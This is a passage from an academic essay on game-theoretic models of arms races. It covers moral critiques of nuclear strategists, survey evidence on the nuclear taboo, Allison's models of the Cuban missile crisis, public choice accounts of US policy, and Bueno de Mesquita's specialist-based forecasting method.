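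The zero-sum charge is unfair to Schelling, whose games were not zero-sum. The objection to the assumption about motives is harder to dismiss, because the arming game makes the same assumption. Morton Davis, a mathematician who had written an introduction to game theory, defended the method in an exchange of letters with Harding. He wrote that game theorists take the players' attitudes as given, whether hostile, compassionate or mixed. They resemble the Cheshire cat, who wouldn't recommend a road until Alice told him where she wanted to go.

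The arithmetic supports Davis. Suppose that A adds to its own payoff a fraction *w* of B's. If B chooses restraint, A gets 3 + 3*w* from restraint and 4 + *w* from arming. If B arms, A gets 1 + 4*w* from restraint and 2 + 2*w* from arming. In both cases restraint is better when *w* is above one half, so a state that cares about its rival more than half as much as about itself is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Harding replied that game theorists' examples nearly all assume the simplest self-interest, and that a theory can conceal moral assumptions by restricting the behaviour it covers. He was right about the practice, since modellers usually set *w* at zero without saying so, although the mathematics does not require it.

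In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an article that preceded his book, Green attacked the strategists' claim to be scientists. To calculate the best strategy, an analyst has to put numbers on values, and Green saw no reason to think anyone could do this for the things at stake in national survival. Anyone who calls deterrence "rational" for the United States also claims to know what Americans value, although only some of their values support it. Green thought the strategists had put policies they already favoured into logical form without showing that the policies were right. He complained that Schelling, in his later work, treated general disarmament with disdain. A model can therefore leave morality out of its list of options as well as its payoffs.

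### How the strategists answered

Bernard Brodie was a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, the research institute that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. In *Morals and Strategy* (1964), he protested that America's intellectual and moral leaders treated people who worked on defence as if they had betrayed their intellectual heritage. His colleague Herman Kahn, the best-known writer on how to fight and survive a nuclear war, answered moral criticism of his book *On Thermonuclear War* in a letter. Kahn had used objective methods in the hope of gaining important knowledge, which he argued moral understanding needs "if it is not to be founded on ignorance or error".

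Kahn was right that facts matter to moral judgement, since a war that kills 90 million people is much harder to justify than one that kills 2 million. But Green had pointed out that Kahn's figures for a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million dead to 90 million, so Kahn had not supplied the knowledge his defence relied on. The defence also leaves Green's question about whose values the calculation uses unanswered.

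In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968) thought some attacks on strategists too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but said that others raised important issues. In *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, Betts (1997) defended the field itself on moral grounds. He argued that governments will use force anyway, and that if nobody preserves the skill of analysing it, their decisions will be uninformed and therefore irresponsible. This is a good reason to have strategists, but it doesn't help them decide what to put in a payoff table.

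The history of RAND suggests that its strategists had moral views but kept them out of their formal work. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), people at RAND rarely discussed ethics, and their highly rational style of argument almost excluded moral language. Yet moral judgements emerged in the mid-1950s when staff acted out a political-military exercise called the Cold War Game. Many of the participants had fled or lived through the Second World War.

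### A cost, a rule or a later judgement

Few people think buying tanks is wrong, so this example assumes that arming in the arming game means building a weapon many people consider indefensible, such as nerve gas. A modeller can represent the moral objection as a deduction from the payoff for arming, represent it as a rule, or leave it out and judge the model's result afterwards.

The modeller can represent a moral limit as a cost by subtracting an amount *m* from A's payoff whenever A arms. Arming alone is then worth 4 − *m* and joint arming 2 − *m*, while the payoffs from restraint stay at 3 and 1. Restraint becomes dominant when *m* is above 1. If *m* is 0.5, A still arms and regrets it, which is how Harding thought people often behave toward opponents they partly like. A small cost has more effect in the Stag Hunt, where A restrains if *p*, the chance that B restrains, is at least (1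 − *m*)/2. A cost of 0.5 therefore lowers the chance A requires from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

A rule removes the option. A does not compare arming with restraint, because arming isn't on its list.

The two methods can give the same answer until the stakes rise. Suppose *m* is 2 and all the material payoffs are multiplied by ten, perhaps because the rivalry is now over ten provinces instead of one. The advantage of arming rises from 1 to 10, and a cost of 2 no longer outweighs it. (If the modeller also multiplied *m* by ten, nothing would change, because the units are arbitrary. The test assumes that the wrong stays the same size while the prize grows.)

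| Treatment of morality | Original stakes | Stakes ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2 | A restrains: 3 against 2 if B restrains, 1 against 0 if B arms | A arms: 38 against 30 if B restrains, 18 against 10 if B arms |
| Rule | A restrains | A restrains |
| Left out | The solution is to arm, and somebody then judges whether that is acceptable | The same |

In practice, a moral rule is hard to distinguish from a large moral penalty, because many people who hold a rule would break it to prevent a catastrophe. If A refuses to arm unless the advantage exceeds 50, it makes the same choices as a state that subtracts a moral penalty of 50 from the value of arming. An observer who has seen only smaller stakes can't tell whether A has a rule or a large penalty.

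The moral penalty may also grow with the stakes. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Kenny argued that a country which won a nuclear war by mass killing would have destroyed its claim to have values worth fighting for. On this view, the wrong reduces the value of winning. If arming reduces A's gain by a share *h*, restraint is dominant when *h* is above one half, and multiplying the payoffs by ten does not change this. A modeller who subtracts a fixed *m* therefore assumes, and needs to argue, that a large enough prize can justify anything.

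Rules also affect what rivals do. Take the earlier case in which two security seekers each put the chance that the other is greedy at 0.6. Both arm, and each gets 2. Now suppose A has a rule against arming and B knows it. B will restrain itself if it is a security seeker and arm if it is greedy. A can expect 0.4(4) + 0.6(1) = 2.2, slightly more than it gets without the rule. But if being unarmed against a greedy rival gave A −5 instead of 1, its expected payoff would fall to −1.4. A known rule reassures frightened rivals but encourages greedy ones, so whether it helps the state depends on how common each type is and how vulnerable the state is when unarmed. A also has to convince B that the rule is real, which a promise alone won't do.

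Nuclear deterrence makes the problem worse, because the state is threatening the very act its morality forbids. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka examined cases where a state can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. Kavka expected few real cases, since a bluff is usually enough, but noted that writers on strategy often insist that deterrence works only if the defender means the threat. Kenny quotes Colin Gray, a hawkish American strategist, as saying that a country founded on a commitment to individual life and liberty cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear exchange against civilians. If Gray was right, an analyst who leaves American morality out of the table will overestimate how seriously a rival takes American threats.

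Davis proposed solving the game first and judging the answer on moral grounds afterwards. This can work for an adviser, who solves the game and lets a minister reject the solution, provided that the adviser also reports how the other options compare. Its main weakness is that it doesn't work for a forecast. In the Stag Hunt, A should show restraint if a moral rule will keep B from arming, but should probably arm if B is frightened and has no such rule. Because B's morality changes A's best choice, a forecaster has to include it before solving the game.

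### Do moral limits hold?

The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf War of 1991, although its opponents on the battlefield had none. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), argued that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this and that a widespread belief that such weapons are unacceptable also restrained American leaders. Some of her best evidence comes from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who told colleagues in 1953 that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. Dulles had no reason to invent an obstacle to his own policy, so his complaint is good evidence that the taboo existed. It also suggests that he saw the taboo as a penalty imposed by other people rather than a rule of his own. Green cites a later statement by Eisenhower that he had favoured using atomic bombs in Korea if China did not agree to a truce. China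 did agree, so the Korean case doesn't show whether the taboo would have held if it had refused.

Survey experiments can vary the stakes directly. Press, Sagan and Valentino (*Atomic Aversion*, 2013) asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and mostly judges it by military utility. If everyone had held a rule against nuclear use, the share would not have changed. But about half of the respondents still preferred the conventional strike when it was half as likely to succeed, and some of them may have held such a rule.

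Sagan and Valentino then wrote a scenario in which the United States could end a ground war against Iran and save some 20,000 of its soldiers by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. In their 2017 results, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a strike expected to kill 100,000 civilians, and about as many approved when the expected toll was 2 million. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, 84 per cent of those who supported the strike held Iran's leaders morally responsible. These respondents still made moral judgements, but used them to blame the other side.

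*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the Iran experiment, run in autumn 2024 with 2,957 American adults. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and gave one more group no information about troop deaths. The alternative was a bomb that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians and, in most versions, reduce American losses to zero. Support for the bomb rose with the number of soldiers at risk, even among people opposed to nuclear weapons. Support for the larger strike was still significant when it would save only 100 soldiers. Respondents who chose it in that case accepted 20,000 Iranian deaths for each American life saved, though the strike would also end the war sooner.

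The results so far fit a penalty that higher stakes can outweigh, but two others don't fit any fixed penalty. In one pair of conditions the bomb saved 8,000 soldiers, either by cutting losses from 8,000 to zero or from 20,000 to 12,000. The civilian toll was the same, yet fewer people supported the bomb in the second case. The researchers also found that people appalled by a strike that would kill many thousands may accept it as a "lesser evil" when they see it beside one that would kill millions. For a state with fixed payoffs, adding a worse option shouldn't make an existing one more attractive. If *m* depends on which other options are available, an analyst can't measure it in one crisis and use the same number in the next.

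Restraint also depends on information. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, a campaign group's summary of an experiment, reports that vivid details of a nuclear attack's effects lowered support on both moral and self-interested grounds. Experiments of this kind find less restraint than ordinary polls. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, suggest this is because a standard question measures a considered opinion in the abstract, while a simulated crisis measures an emotional attitude. A modeller has to decide whether leaders would act on the considered opinion or the emotional attitude, and a real crisis would presumably be more emotional than a poll or a simulation.

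Americans are not unusual in their support for nuclear strikes, at least compared with Indians. Schwartz (2024) notes that American planners wrote in 1950 that foreigners, even allies, would judge American nuclear use more harshly than Americans would. Survey experiments in the United States and India, summarised first-hand in Lawfare, tested such expectations. Respondents supported nuclear use by an ally or partner at least as much as use by their own government, and support for foreign countries' strikes ranged from 37 to 54 per cent. None of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Smetana and Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians about nuclear use against NATO countries. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian opinion had stayed stable despite the invasion of Ukraine and the threats that came with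 it.

Members of the public can influence the people who order nuclear strikes. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports an experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and British and American government employees significantly more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons. The armed forces might refuse to take part. Polling described on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money found that American troops and veterans regard nuclear attacks on populated areas as unlawful about as often as other Americans do. Together, the surveys suggest that much of the public abandons the moral limit as the stakes rise, but that an unknown number of people, including some in uniform, may treat it as a fixed rule.

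A moral limit on nuclear use can be modeled as a penalty that depends on casualties or as a rule against nuclear weapons as such. The distinction is important because newer low-yield, guided warheads should kill fewer civilians than older ones, which makes nuclear use easier to accept under the penalty but not under the rule.

Morality can also enter a model through beliefs. Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy, in *See No Evil, Speak No Evil?* (2022), argued that people decide whether another state is a threat largely by judging its morals. They used computer analysis of the words that accompany talk of threat and harm in large collections of text, a survey experiment in Russia, surveys of the Chinese public and a study of Hitler's thinking on foreign policy. Suppose A is a security seeker that arms if it thinks the chance that B is greedy is above one half. A puts that chance at 0.3, then sees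 B bomb a hospital in a third country. If A thinks greedy states are three times as likely to do that, its estimate rises to 0.56 and it arms. A's moral sense has made it more dangerous to B, but an analyst who represented morality only as a penalty for arming would have predicted that it made A less likely to arm.

### Realist ethics

Some realists deny that they ever left morality out. *In Defense of Realism* observes that self-described realists rarely dismiss morality, and that critics insist realism requires this. Morgenthau, the founder of postwar realism, doubted that reason could master politics but accepted that moral rules apply to it. He wrote that "there can be no political morality without prudence", by which he meant that a statesman must consider the consequences of an action that seems moral. This seems to make morality a cost to weigh against others, but Morgenthau also wrote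 in *Politics among Nations* that statesmen refuse to consider some useful means at all, because moral rules "interpose an absolute barrier". One of his examples was Churchill's protest when Stalin proposed to shoot 50,000 German officers. Morgenthau thus thought that states face both moral costs and absolute moral rules, so a matrix that includes neither misrepresents his view.

Schuett, a former civil servant who wants to revive classical realism for democracies, says Morgenthau saw all political theory as both descriptive and normative. But prudence settles few arguments. Morgenthau opposed the Vietnam War because he thought it didn't serve American interests, while Henry Kissinger, whom Schuett also lists as a classical realist, helped run it.

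Realists also reply that moral crusades do more harm than calculated self-interest. The model partly supports this, because adding moral concerns to the payoff table doesn't necessarily make a state more restrained. A security seeker that regards B's government as evil may want a military advantage over it for moral reasons. If it wants this enough, it will arm no matter how peaceful it believes B to be, just as a greedy state would.

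Mearsheimer's examples of crusades are the American wars to spread liberal democracy in the Middle East. Karkour reports that he also condemns attempts to wipe out a defeated rival, such as Rome's destruction of Carthage, as "not only morally bankrupt but also strategically unnecessary". Carthage is an easy case because moral and strategic reasons both count against destroying it. Mearsheimer's theory gives a state no reason to refrain from an atrocity that would make it safer.

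Karkour's objection concerns the wars a state decides not to fight. A fair judgement of a failed intervention also considers the harm that staying out could have done, as it did in Rwanda. Mearsheimer accepts that great powers may promote human rights abroad as long as this doesn't conflict with the balance of power. Karkour doubts that intervening in Rwanda, Bosnia or Kosovo would have conflicted with it, so the theory can't show which of these interventions would have been hubris. The warning against crusades is a sound reason to consider the harm they do, but that harm still has to be weighed against the harm of staying out.

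Realists' main reply is that they explain what states do without endorsing it. Paul Poast, a colleague of Mearsheimer's at Chicago, has defended him by arguing that realism is both a school of analysis and a policy position, and that mistakes in the policy don't make the analysis useless. The distinction is valid, and it works for Waltz, who wanted only to explain recurring outcomes. Mearsheimer can't use it as easily, because he says offensive realism is mainly descriptive but "also a prescriptive theory", which states should follow because it identifies the best way to survive.

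Karkour tests the prescriptions against Mearsheimer's public comments. Mearsheimer recommends containing China and admits there is a serious chance of war, possibly nuclear. He says leaders must be able to understand and control escalation, but his theory includes no method for doing so, and he has said he hopes the competition won't turn into a hot war. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he wrote that "one can only hope" leaders would avoid catastrophic escalation. He regards American policy toward Israel as an exception to his theory and blames it on a domestic lobby. He calls Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide, but he thinks the lobby leaves presidents unable to act, and again he can offer only hope. Karkour answers with Kenneth Roth's suggestion that other governments could put pressure on Trump, who had already distanced himself from Israel's prime minister in some respects.

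Karkour also argues that this hope helps to turn the theory into an ideology that justifies American power. That is less convincing, since Mearsheimer has spent years attacking American policy on NATO enlargement and Israel. Karkour's point about China is more damaging. Walt thinks East Asia has enough strong industrial states to check China without an all-out contest, and he recommends a managed competition that keeps the risk of war low. To choose between his advice and Mearsheimer's, a government would have to compare the risk of nuclear war under containment with the danger of a Chinese-dominated Asia. It would also have to decide how many other people's lives it may risk for its own security. Mearsheimer's theory has no answer to either question. An analyst who uses the arming game to conclude that A *should* arm has still taken a position on the second, because leaving the people A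 endangers out of the payoff table gives their lives zero weight.

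## Choosing the players and using local knowledge

The arming game gives A a single payoff for each outcome, as though everyone in A's government agreed on what each outcome was worth. Suppose instead that three ministries must choose among an arms treaty, a modest arms programme and a full one.

| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Treaty | Modest programme | Full programme |
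| Treasury | Modest programme | Full programme | Treaty |
| Army | Full programme | Treaty | Modest programme |

The treasury puts the treaty last because it expects the treaty to collapse and leave a bigger bill. The army prefers the treaty to a modest programme because the modest programme would alarm B without being able to stop it. Each ministry's ranking is consistent, but the cabinet has no overall ranking, because two of the three ministries prefer the treaty to the modest programme, two prefer the modest programme to the full one, and two prefer the full programme to the treaty.

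The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. The result depends on the agenda. If the cabinet first chooses between the treaty and the modest programme, then compares the winner with the full programme, it chooses the full programme. If it compares the two programmes first, it chooses the treaty. No set of payoffs for A can represent this cabinet, because payoffs always rank the options in some order.

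A modeller can reply that the members of a government don't have equal power. A president or prime minister can make the final decision, so the modeller can use that person's ranking as A's. This is a good reply if the leader's choice determines what the state does.

### The missile crisis without a single player

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) chose this case because a small group of men made the decision under the threat of nuclear war, conditions that should suit the single-player model unusually well.

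On the single-player account, which Allison calls Model I, the United States compared six courses of action, from doing nothing to invading. It chose the blockade because this was firmer than diplomacy, less rash than an attack, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. An analyst who uses Model I explains an action by finding a goal that makes it reasonable. Allison compares this analyst to someone watching a chess game on a screen who can't see who is moving the pieces. The moves might come from one player trying to win, as the viewer would naturally guess, from a loose alliance of organisations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from several people bargaining over each move. Such bargaining might produce a rook's move that loses their side a knight but makes the rook the chief guardian of the palace.

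Allison's Model II, the organisational model, starts from those routines. A large organisation can act reliably only if its members follow procedures they have already practised, so a leader mostly chooses among things that organisations already know how to do. Organisations also have their own aims. When Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share of defence spending, the Air Force protested. It evidently cared about its gains relative to those of the Army and the Navy.

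Allison traces the date of the discovery to routines and disputes of this sort. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but his report took nine days to reach headquarters. On 19 September, before it arrived, the chiefs of American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. No U-2 had photographed the west of the island since 5 September. After Chinese forces shot one down over the mainland on 9 September, the committee that approved flights kept the planes away from western Cuba, where anti-aircraft missiles were almost ready. On 4 October the committee ordered a flight over the area, but the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly it, and the successful flight took place on 14 October. Allison quotes Kennedy's doubt that he would have chosen as prudently if the photographs had come even later.

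Organisations also determined which options Kennedy thought he had. Most of his advisers at first liked a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force instead planned as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots and airports, and added the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo for the Navy's sake. Its commander of tactical forces told Kennedy he could not guarantee that a surgical strike would be more than 90 per cent effective. According to Allison, no careful study supported this. Air Force planners had listed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would catch them. The following week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, which made the surgical strike a real option.

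Allison's evidence doesn't fully support his flat claim that the Air Force's estimate was false, because the six-day figure is relevant only to the worry that the missiles might move. His own Model I account mentions two other worries, that crews might fire some missiles during the attack and that the Americans might not have found them all. Still, if the planners hadn't examined the option, somebody else had already narrowed Kennedy's choices.

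How the Navy carried out the blockade is more disputed. The British ambassador suggested stopping ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Kennedy agreed. According to published accounts, the Navy protested and then obeyed. But Allison concluded that the Navy never moved the line, because the place where a destroyer's crew boarded the freighter Marcula showed that the destroyer was still on the original line, about 500 miles from Cuba's eastern tip. This is an inference, and participants remembered events differently. If Allison is right, Kennedy had the same kind of trouble that Franklin Roosevelt described when he said that changing anything in the Navy was "like punching a feather bed".

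Model III, the model of bureaucratic politics, describes government leaders who hold different posts, see different sides of a problem and bargain with one another. The result may be something none of them intended. The cabinet with the circular preferences is a small example.

### How far to divide the state

Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), which became a standard text. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, praised its influence but found serious faults in all three models.

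Bendor and Hammond think Model I is too weak to be a fair test of treating the state as a single player. Allison's rational state seems to have one goal, consider only one moment, be certain about everything and hardly think about its opponent's reply. They sketch a better version, in which the United States inspects Cuba closely or casually and the Soviet Union installs missiles or doesn't. The Soviet Union wants to install them only if the inspection is casual. The United States gets 2 if it inspects casually and there are no missiles, 1 if it inspects closely and there are missiles, and −1 if it inspects closely when there are none or casually when there are some.

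No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one side always wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random with particular probabilities. The Soviet Union installs missiles 60 per cent of the time, because at that rate close and casual inspection are both worth 0.2 to the United States. Two perfectly rational states will therefore sometimes surprise each other, so the American surprise in October 1962 doesn't by itself prove that bureaucrats had mishandled the evidence.

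Bendor and Hammond argue, against Model II, that simple rules can produce complex behaviour that is hard to predict. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a simple way of moving, yet no one will ever play through all its possible games. They also describe an official who has two ways of doing a job and becomes more likely to use whichever has just worked. If one succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, their formula implies that the official will use the better one only about two-thirds of the time, even in the long run. Predicting that tomorrow will look like today, as Allison recommends, will often be wrong for this official.

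Organisations can also perform better than the individuals in them. The Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of the Polaris missile. If each of four teams has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Allison emphasised how routines restricted Kennedy, but Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have run a blockade without established procedures.

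Bendor and Hammond's objection to Model III is the most useful for choosing players. Kennedy had appointed his senior officials and could dismiss them, so it isn't clear why he would need to bargain with them. On Allison's own evidence, Kennedy and his closest associates favoured the blockade, so it wasn't a compromise that nobody wanted. Officials who want the same thing may also quarrel over what will work. Bendor and Hammond cite research finding that bureaucratic politics flourishes mainly when a president pays little attention or has no clear preference. They add that Model III includes so many influences that it is hard to say what it excludes. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book neither explained the crisis nor cleared up all the conceptual problems of the first edition.

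A model with a single player explains rather well why Kennedy chose a blockade, but it is worse at explaining when he had to choose, what options he thought he had, and possibly where the ships went. An analyst can keep one player for a decision that the leader is watching closely and add organisations for the rest.

The modeller can do this without abandoning the matrix. Suppose A, a security seeker in the Stag Hunt, thinks B's president is 60 per cent likely to choose restraint. If the president's decision settled what B does, A would show restraint too, because it needs only a 50 per cent chance that B will. But suppose B's army has a one-in-five chance of carrying on with its programme whatever the president decides. The chance that B shows restraint is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, so A arms. The model still has two players, and the one number added to it, the chance that the army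 ignores an order for restraint, has to come from someone who knows B's army.

### Hanania and the interests behind a strategy

The officials in Allison's account worry about the country's safety, but Hanania, in *Public Choice Theory and the Illusion of Grand Strategy* (2022), doubts that the United States pursues any such goal consistently. Public choice theory applies economists' assumptions about self-interest to voters, politicians and officials. Small groups with a lot at stake tend to get their way, because each member of the general public has too little to gain from opposing them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* lists the groups that matter in Hanania's account: weapons manufacturers, who employ voters; military and national security officials, who push for more spending; and foreign governments with economic ties to the United States. Econlib's *Hanania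 Highlights I* quotes Hanania as writing that officials decide "mostly on the basis of short-term political considerations".

Iraq is his main example. He thinks George W. Bush invaded in 2003 because he was angry, sensed that a wider war on terror was good politics, and had appointed people who already had a target in mind and told him the invasion would be easy. The decision to stay and rebuild the country was made later and casually. On 8 May 2003 Paul Bremer, whom Bush had chosen to run Iraq, persuaded him in a private meeting to drop the plan for an early transfer of power. Zalmay Khalilzad, who was working on the new Iraqi government, could not recall any meeting about disbanding the Iraqi army.

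Hanania also notes that, Afghanistan aside, the countries with the most American troops in late 2019 were Japan, Germany, South Korea and Italy. The United States was still garrisoning the countries it had defeated in the Second World War and preparing for another Korean war. He attributes this to inertia and to interest groups that invent new reasons for whatever the country is already doing. He cites a Boston Globe investigation that found that 80 per cent of the three- and four-star generals who retired between 2004 and 2008 became defence executives or consultants.

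In the arming game, suppose A's people are security seekers, but the minister who decides for them gets a private benefit *z* from any arms programme, such as a later job with a contractor. If *p* is the chance that B shows restraint, arming is worth 2 + *p* + *z* to the minister, and restraint is still worth 1 + 3*p*. The minister shows restraint only if *p* is at least (1 + *z*)/2. That threshold is 75 per cent when *z* is 0.5, and when *z* is above 1 the minister always arms. B sees a state that behaves exactly like a greedy one. Inspections of B's shipyards would not change the minister's mind, but a rule about where retired ministers can work might.

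Not all realists defend the Iraq war as strategy. Mearsheimer and Rosato also count that decision as nonrational. Realists can also reply that the location of bases is weak evidence for Hanania's account. North Korea still threatens the South, and Japan is next to China, so a strategist starting afresh might well put troops in South Korea and Japan. Germany and Italy fit Hanania's account better.

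A more general reply is that governments in danger focus on the threat. Hanania's cases come from an extremely secure country, which could be careless without putting itself at much risk. A government that expects an invasion next spring is less free to follow its contractors' preferences, and its ministries have more reason to agree. I expect this is true of many small states with hostile neighbours, although their ministries may still disagree about how to respond.

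The public choice account also has an internal difficulty. Hanania explains American engagement with China between 1990 and 2016 by the influence of businesses that wanted to trade, and the later hostility by a need for a new enemy. Either policy would have suited some concentrated interest. To forecast which interest will prevail, an analyst needs to know how strong each group is and how much it cares, which neither game theory nor public choice theory provides.

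### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Critics who say that a model ignores local knowledge may mean that the modeller doesn't know the country. They may instead mean that nobody has all the relevant knowledge, because it is scattered among thousands of people who could not write all of it down.

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. A planner can collect statistics, but much of what makes an economy work is knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Market prices let other people benefit from this knowledge without anybody collecting it. No price conveys what a border guard or an attaché has noticed, so ministries rely on reports passed upward.

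The political scientist James Scott added in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that states simplify what they govern so that officials can measure it. German foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and did well at first. Later plantings did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away things the trees turned out to need. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how that such schemes ignore, such as a ship's pilot's knowledge of a particular harbour.

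Allison's account of the missiles contains both kinds of knowledge. The agent's sighting was an ordinary fact that was somewhere in the American intelligence system on 19 September but had not reached the people writing the estimate. A Colonel Wright at the CIA relied more on skill when he noticed that the anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba formed a trapezoid, like sites that guarded strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. Another officer could have looked at the same photographs and missed the pattern.

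This is a problem for the player as well as for the modeller. A modeller who gives "the United States" a belief about Soviet missiles assumes that somebody has already combined the information from the agent, the photographs and the colonel. The modeller can allow for late or missing information by making the belief vaguer, but needs considerable institutional knowledge to decide how vague it should be, and about what.

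### The quarrel over area studies

The complaint that modellers don't know the country led to a bitter argument in American universities in the 1990s. Area specialists learn a region's languages, history and politics, often over a whole career. In 1994 Chalmers Johnson, a leading specialist on Japan, and E. B. Keehn attacked rational choice in Asian studies in "A Disaster in the Making". Their main target was a book by Mark Ramseyer and Frances Rosenbluth, who had argued that Japan's ruling politicians controlled its famously powerful bureaucrats. Johnson had long argued that the bureaucrats were in charge.

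Robert Bates, a political scientist who used rational choice and had done fieldwork in Africa, took the other side in 1996 as head of the American Political Science Association's comparative politics section. Walt reports that Bates distinguished "social scientists" from "area specialists", which implies that the specialists are not scientific. Bates thought that political science was at last "becoming equipped to handle area knowledge in rigorous ways", and complained that area specialists objected to methods they lacked the training to understand. Walt worried about what would happen to scholars who did not use formal models if universities came to judge competence by technical skill.

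Ramseyer and Rosenbluth both knew Japan and its language, so ignorance of the country was not really the trouble in this case. Both sides saw much the same fact, that politicians seldom overruled bureaucrats. This could happen because the bureaucrats ruled, or because they were careful never to propose anything the politicians would reject. The theory of delegation helps an analyst notice that there are two explanations. Choosing between them takes evidence about promotions, drafts that officials withdrew, and conversations before the meeting, and a specialist is much more likely to know where to find it.

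Hedley Bull had defended judgement on broader grounds in 1966, two years before his article on the critics of strategic studies. He favoured what he called the classical approach, which draws on philosophy, history and law and openly relies on judgement, and he said the modellers were as remote from real politics as Victorian nuns were from the study of sex. He argued that scholars who accepted only what they could strictly verify or prove would have very little of importance to say about international relations. In his view, general claims about the subject have to come from an imperfect process of perception and intuition, so they can only be tentative.

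Bull was right that judgement can't be avoided, because somebody has to decide that a situation is a Stag Hunt before anyone can solve it as one. But two experienced people often judge the same situation differently, as the diplomat and the minister did over B's aims. Bull's approach gives them a reason to be modest but no particular way to find out who is right.

### Asking specialists for the inputs

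The modellers' best reply is to divide the work between country specialists and the model. Specialists know who matters in a country and what those people want. They may be less good at calculating what happens when a dozen such groups push against one another. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, has made forecasts this way since the early 1980s. Walt quotes him as writing that "formal, explicit theorizing takes intellectual precedence over empiricism", but his method can't be used until somebody who knows the country has answered his questions.

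He first asks specialists to define the issue as a scale, usually from 0 to 100, and to list every group that will try to influence the decision. For each group they then estimate three things:

- Its position, meaning the point on the scale that it currently supports.
- Its capability, meaning how much influence it could have if it used everything it had.
- Its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with the others on its desk.

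A group's effective weight is its capability multiplied by its salience. The simplest forecast is the weighted median, the position at which the running total of the weights, counted from one end of the scale, first passes half of their sum.

In this example, 0 stands for a treaty with no new arms, 20 for a modest programme and 100 for a full one. The modeller first assumes that all three ministries care equally, then asks a specialist how much each one cares.

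| Group | Position | Capability | Weight if all care equally | Salience reported by the specialist | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Treasury | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Army | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Total | | | 120 | | 49 |
| **Forecast** | | | **20** | | **100** |

With equal salience, half the total weight is 60. The foreign ministry's weight is 50, and adding the treasury's takes the total to 90, so the forecast is the treasury's position, 20. The treasury and the army together can defeat a treaty by 70 to 50, and the foreign ministry and the treasury can defeat a full programme by 90 to 30.

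With the specialist's figures, half the total is 24.5. The foreign ministry and the treasury together reach only 22, so the forecast jumps to 100. The weakest of the three groups gets everything it wants because the other two are busy with something else. Nobody would guess this from a list of ministries and their budgets, but someone who has worked in the capital might know it.

In this example, the forecast depends heavily on the specialist's estimates. If the army's salience were 0.7 instead of 0.9, its weight would be 21, less than the other two players' combined 22, and the forecast would go back to 20. The same would happen if the treasury's salience were instead raised from 0.3 to 0.5. Two specialists who differ by 0.2 on one player's salience can therefore forecast different policies. An advantage of the method is that they can see exactly where they disagree and investigate further.

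Bueno de Mesquita's full method then simulates bargaining. Each group decides whether to press another to change its position by comparing what it might gain with how likely it is to fail and what it would lose if it did. Some groups give way or compromise, the computer recalculates the median, and the process repeats until no group expects to gain much from continuing. If the army in the equal-salience case persuaded the treasury to move from 20 to 60, the forecast would also move to 60. These calculations use no further information from the specialist, so their assumptions about how groups bargain have to be right for every country.

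Interviewing specialists is a good answer to the complaint that the modeller doesn't know the country. An interviewer can ask for a ministry's position and salience, write them down before the decision, and compare the forecast with what happened, as Bueno de Mesquita and others have done. Interviews also capture some knowledge that people can't put into words. A specialist may feel sure that the army will fight hard over this budget without being able to explain why, and the interviewer can record that feeling as a salience of 0.9. But the number doesn't include the reason, so when circumstances change, the modeller can't tell whether the 0.9 still holds and has to ask again.

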